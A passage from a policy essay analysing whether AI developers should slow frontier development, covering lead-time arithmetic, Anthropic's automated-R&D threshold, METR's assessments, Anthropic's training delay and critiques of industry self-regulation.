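| None | Full | 7 months | 7 months |
| Half | Full | 14 months | 7 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 months | 14 months |
| Half | Half | Indefinitely | No fixed limit |

If the rival's speed is fixed, a halt and a half-speed policy gain the same amount of time, but half speed lets the developer change its mind later with some of its lead intact. If the rival's speed depends on the developer's, slowing down gains more time than the length of the lead, so the common claim that a seven-month lead gains only seven months is wrong.

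A careful developer would not use up its whole lead. If it wanted to stay three months ahead, it could run at half speed for eight months against the independent rival or 16 against the dependent one, gaining four or eight extra months. That falls short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably a deal with China.

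Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume "as slowly as possible without losing to China". When everything else has failed, the worse-hands argument justifies developing AI at this pace, which is far below full speed.

The example treats the United States as one developer, but several competing companies hold the lead over China. If one of them slows to half speed alone, it will soon fall behind the others. That would hurt its business, but it would bring China no closer to the American frontier unless that company had been leading.

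### Has Anthropic met its own conditions?

Anthropic's promises to delay apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those it concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Its latest risk report, from August 2026, covers its models as of 15 July. According to Webull, a financial news feed, Anthropic judged that none of them met the threshold. AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

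It was less sure of this than before, because its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. Another test, of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, still did. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Model 2 scored 62.8% on it, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5.

Anthropic was more doubtful in the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR, which read this version, calculated that one of the indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had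 already crossed the threshold.

By October the evidence was stronger. Most of the METR staff who worked on a second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold of two is well inside that range, so METR's figures do not show whether Anthropic has crossed it.

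The threshold also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone was multiplying the rate of progress by about 1.7 (2^0.8). The policy does not require AI to double the rate by itself, so this part of the test looks satisfied.

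In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She also reports that Anthropic told investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That matters because the first row of Appendix A covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop" as well as those it already has.

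Even so, the first row probably does not require a delay yet. It applies only if there is also clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If he is right, Anthropic can hardly have such evidence or be confident that its lead is significant. There is some evidence of a lead over Google. According to FutureSearch, which makes forecasts about AI, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had not reached Google's own thresholds for automated AI research. But those thresholds differ from Anthropic's, and OpenAI may be closer.

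The second row requires a delay only if every competitor near that level makes a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. That condition almost certainly fails too, since no company earned better than a D+ for existential safety in this year's AI Safety Index. The third row never requires a delay. Anthropic's policy may therefore not require a delay even if the company has reached the capability that worries it most, because its rivals are too close in capability and too careless about safety.

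A finding that a model was highly capable would still have consequences, such as outside review of heavily redacted risk reports. Anthropic also recommends much stronger safeguards at that level, including controls that even a company's chief executive could not bypass. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not commit it to adopt them on its own. The recommendation is sensible, and by making it Anthropic concedes that a careful developer's own leaders could turn out to be the worse hands.

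Anthropic has also changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people who might build them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report says Anthropic's models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Anthropic's stated reason for the change was that the new wording describes the danger better, which may be true, but its models may well have met the old threshold.

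OpenAI's trigger has had more effect. The company paused parts of Astra's development when it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical capability in hacking. Under Appendix A, by contrast, doubt about competitors counts against a delay.

### What companies did after September's calls to slow down

The first promise Anthropic kept was the one about outside evaluators. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six members. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

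METR published its two assessments three weeks later. Outsiders learned that Anthropic, which was calling for slower progress, was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason if the information would help them, but readers have to take both METR's conclusion and Anthropic's reason largely on trust.

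On 30 November Amodei disclosed two further steps. Anthropic delayed its next main training run by at least six weeks, mainly to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. Amodei called this wait an experiment.

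Amodei described a six-week delay as very substantial in such a close race. Lifland estimates that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. His estimate is low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research, so researchers can use the time to find improvements for when the run begins. The delay may still be worthwhile for better security, since a thief could otherwise take the finished model.

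The waiting period would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the arrival of AI that can do nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by Lifland's estimate would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five. All these estimates are medians from wide ranges. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 may roughly reflect how much Anthropic thinks it can do alone.

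Releases have not visibly slowed. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5.1 followed 12 weeks later, on 1 September, according to its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic then released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, shortly after Amodei's essay, and Fable 5.2 in November, at most 13 weeks after Fable 5.1. However, releases are a poor measure of pace, because companies had presumably begun work on these models before September and may be using stronger ones privately. The first model that could show much effect is the one whose training Anthropic has postponed until January.

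OpenAI said in September that it would hold off on going public this year while it continued its safety work, ABC News reported. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. Public shareholders may make it harder for a company to accept a long delay, although Anthropic's founders keep enough votes to overrule them.

### Does every observation favour racing?

One objection to the worse-hands argument is that its supporters can turn any news into a reason to race. They can say that America must hurry to stay ahead if China is close, and must keep its lead if China is far behind. They can also say that the careful companies need to win if models are dangerous, and that nobody needs to slow down if models are safe.

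Under the rules of probability, a finding that China is close and a finding that China is far behind cannot both raise confidence that racing is justified. Suppose someone is 60% confident that it is, and would become 80% confident on learning that China was close. Learning that China was far behind would then have to lower that confidence below 60%. If both findings would raise it, the person should have been more confident to begin with, and the findings are not really evidence for anything.

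The best reply is that both findings can support building frontier AI, but at different speeds. For example, a developer might aim to stay five months ahead of China. That policy would require it to speed up if the gap fell to three months and slow down if the gap grew to nine, so its pace would depend on the evidence.

The reply works only for developers who say how large a lead is enough. Amodei has partly done so. He argues that the US has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions, as Mowshowitz notes approvingly, and he has proposed slowing down within that lead. But neither he nor Anthropic's policy gives a number, so nobody outside the company can tell when it ought to slow down. The new chip rule may provide a test. If Chinese developers fall further behind in 2027, developers who justify building frontier AI as a way to keep it from worse hands should slow down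 more than they have so far.

### Acting alone and setting the pace for others

Trump's adviser David Sacks has challenged the companies that want a slowdown to act alone. The challenge is fair, because no law stops them, and OpenAI's August pause and Anthropic's training delay show that a company can slow down at least a little on its own.

Anthropic conceded in June that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange than a joint one, but said it would mostly hand leadership to whichever developers carried on, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers in several countries to agree, Anthropic said, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*.

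This is a good answer to a demand for a long halt, but a weaker one to a demand for a modest slowdown. If Anthropic slowed down alone, the companies most likely to take the lead would be OpenAI and Google, whose safety grades are close to its own. Anthropic would lose sales and influence, and the total risk might hardly change, but the technology would not pass into clearly worse hands. The answer is much stronger for the United States than for one company, because Chinese developers would be the most likely to gain ground if the whole country slowed down.

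The political scientist Dave Karpf makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He thinks Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the AI industry regulate itself. He argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them when they get in its way, and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. Amodei points out that banks have government supervisors working alongside their staff, but Karpf replies that they are there because the law requires it.

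Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn much less than the lab staff they work beside, they may end up applying to join them. Matching those salaries with industry money would make the evaluators financially dependent on the industry. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

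METR has behaved better so far than this comparison suggests. It publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the July models might have crossed the threshold, even though the finding was awkward for Anthropic, which was about to sell shares. But Anthropic decided what evidence the public could see, and METR could not overrule it. Congress could overrule Anthropic. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena the company, and Mowshowitz agrees.

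In June, OpenAI made a point similar to Karpf's, arguing that decisions about the pace of AI "should not be left to any one lab", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That is right about the industry as a whole, because a company has no authority to set the pace for its competitors, but it needs nobody's permission to slow its own work.
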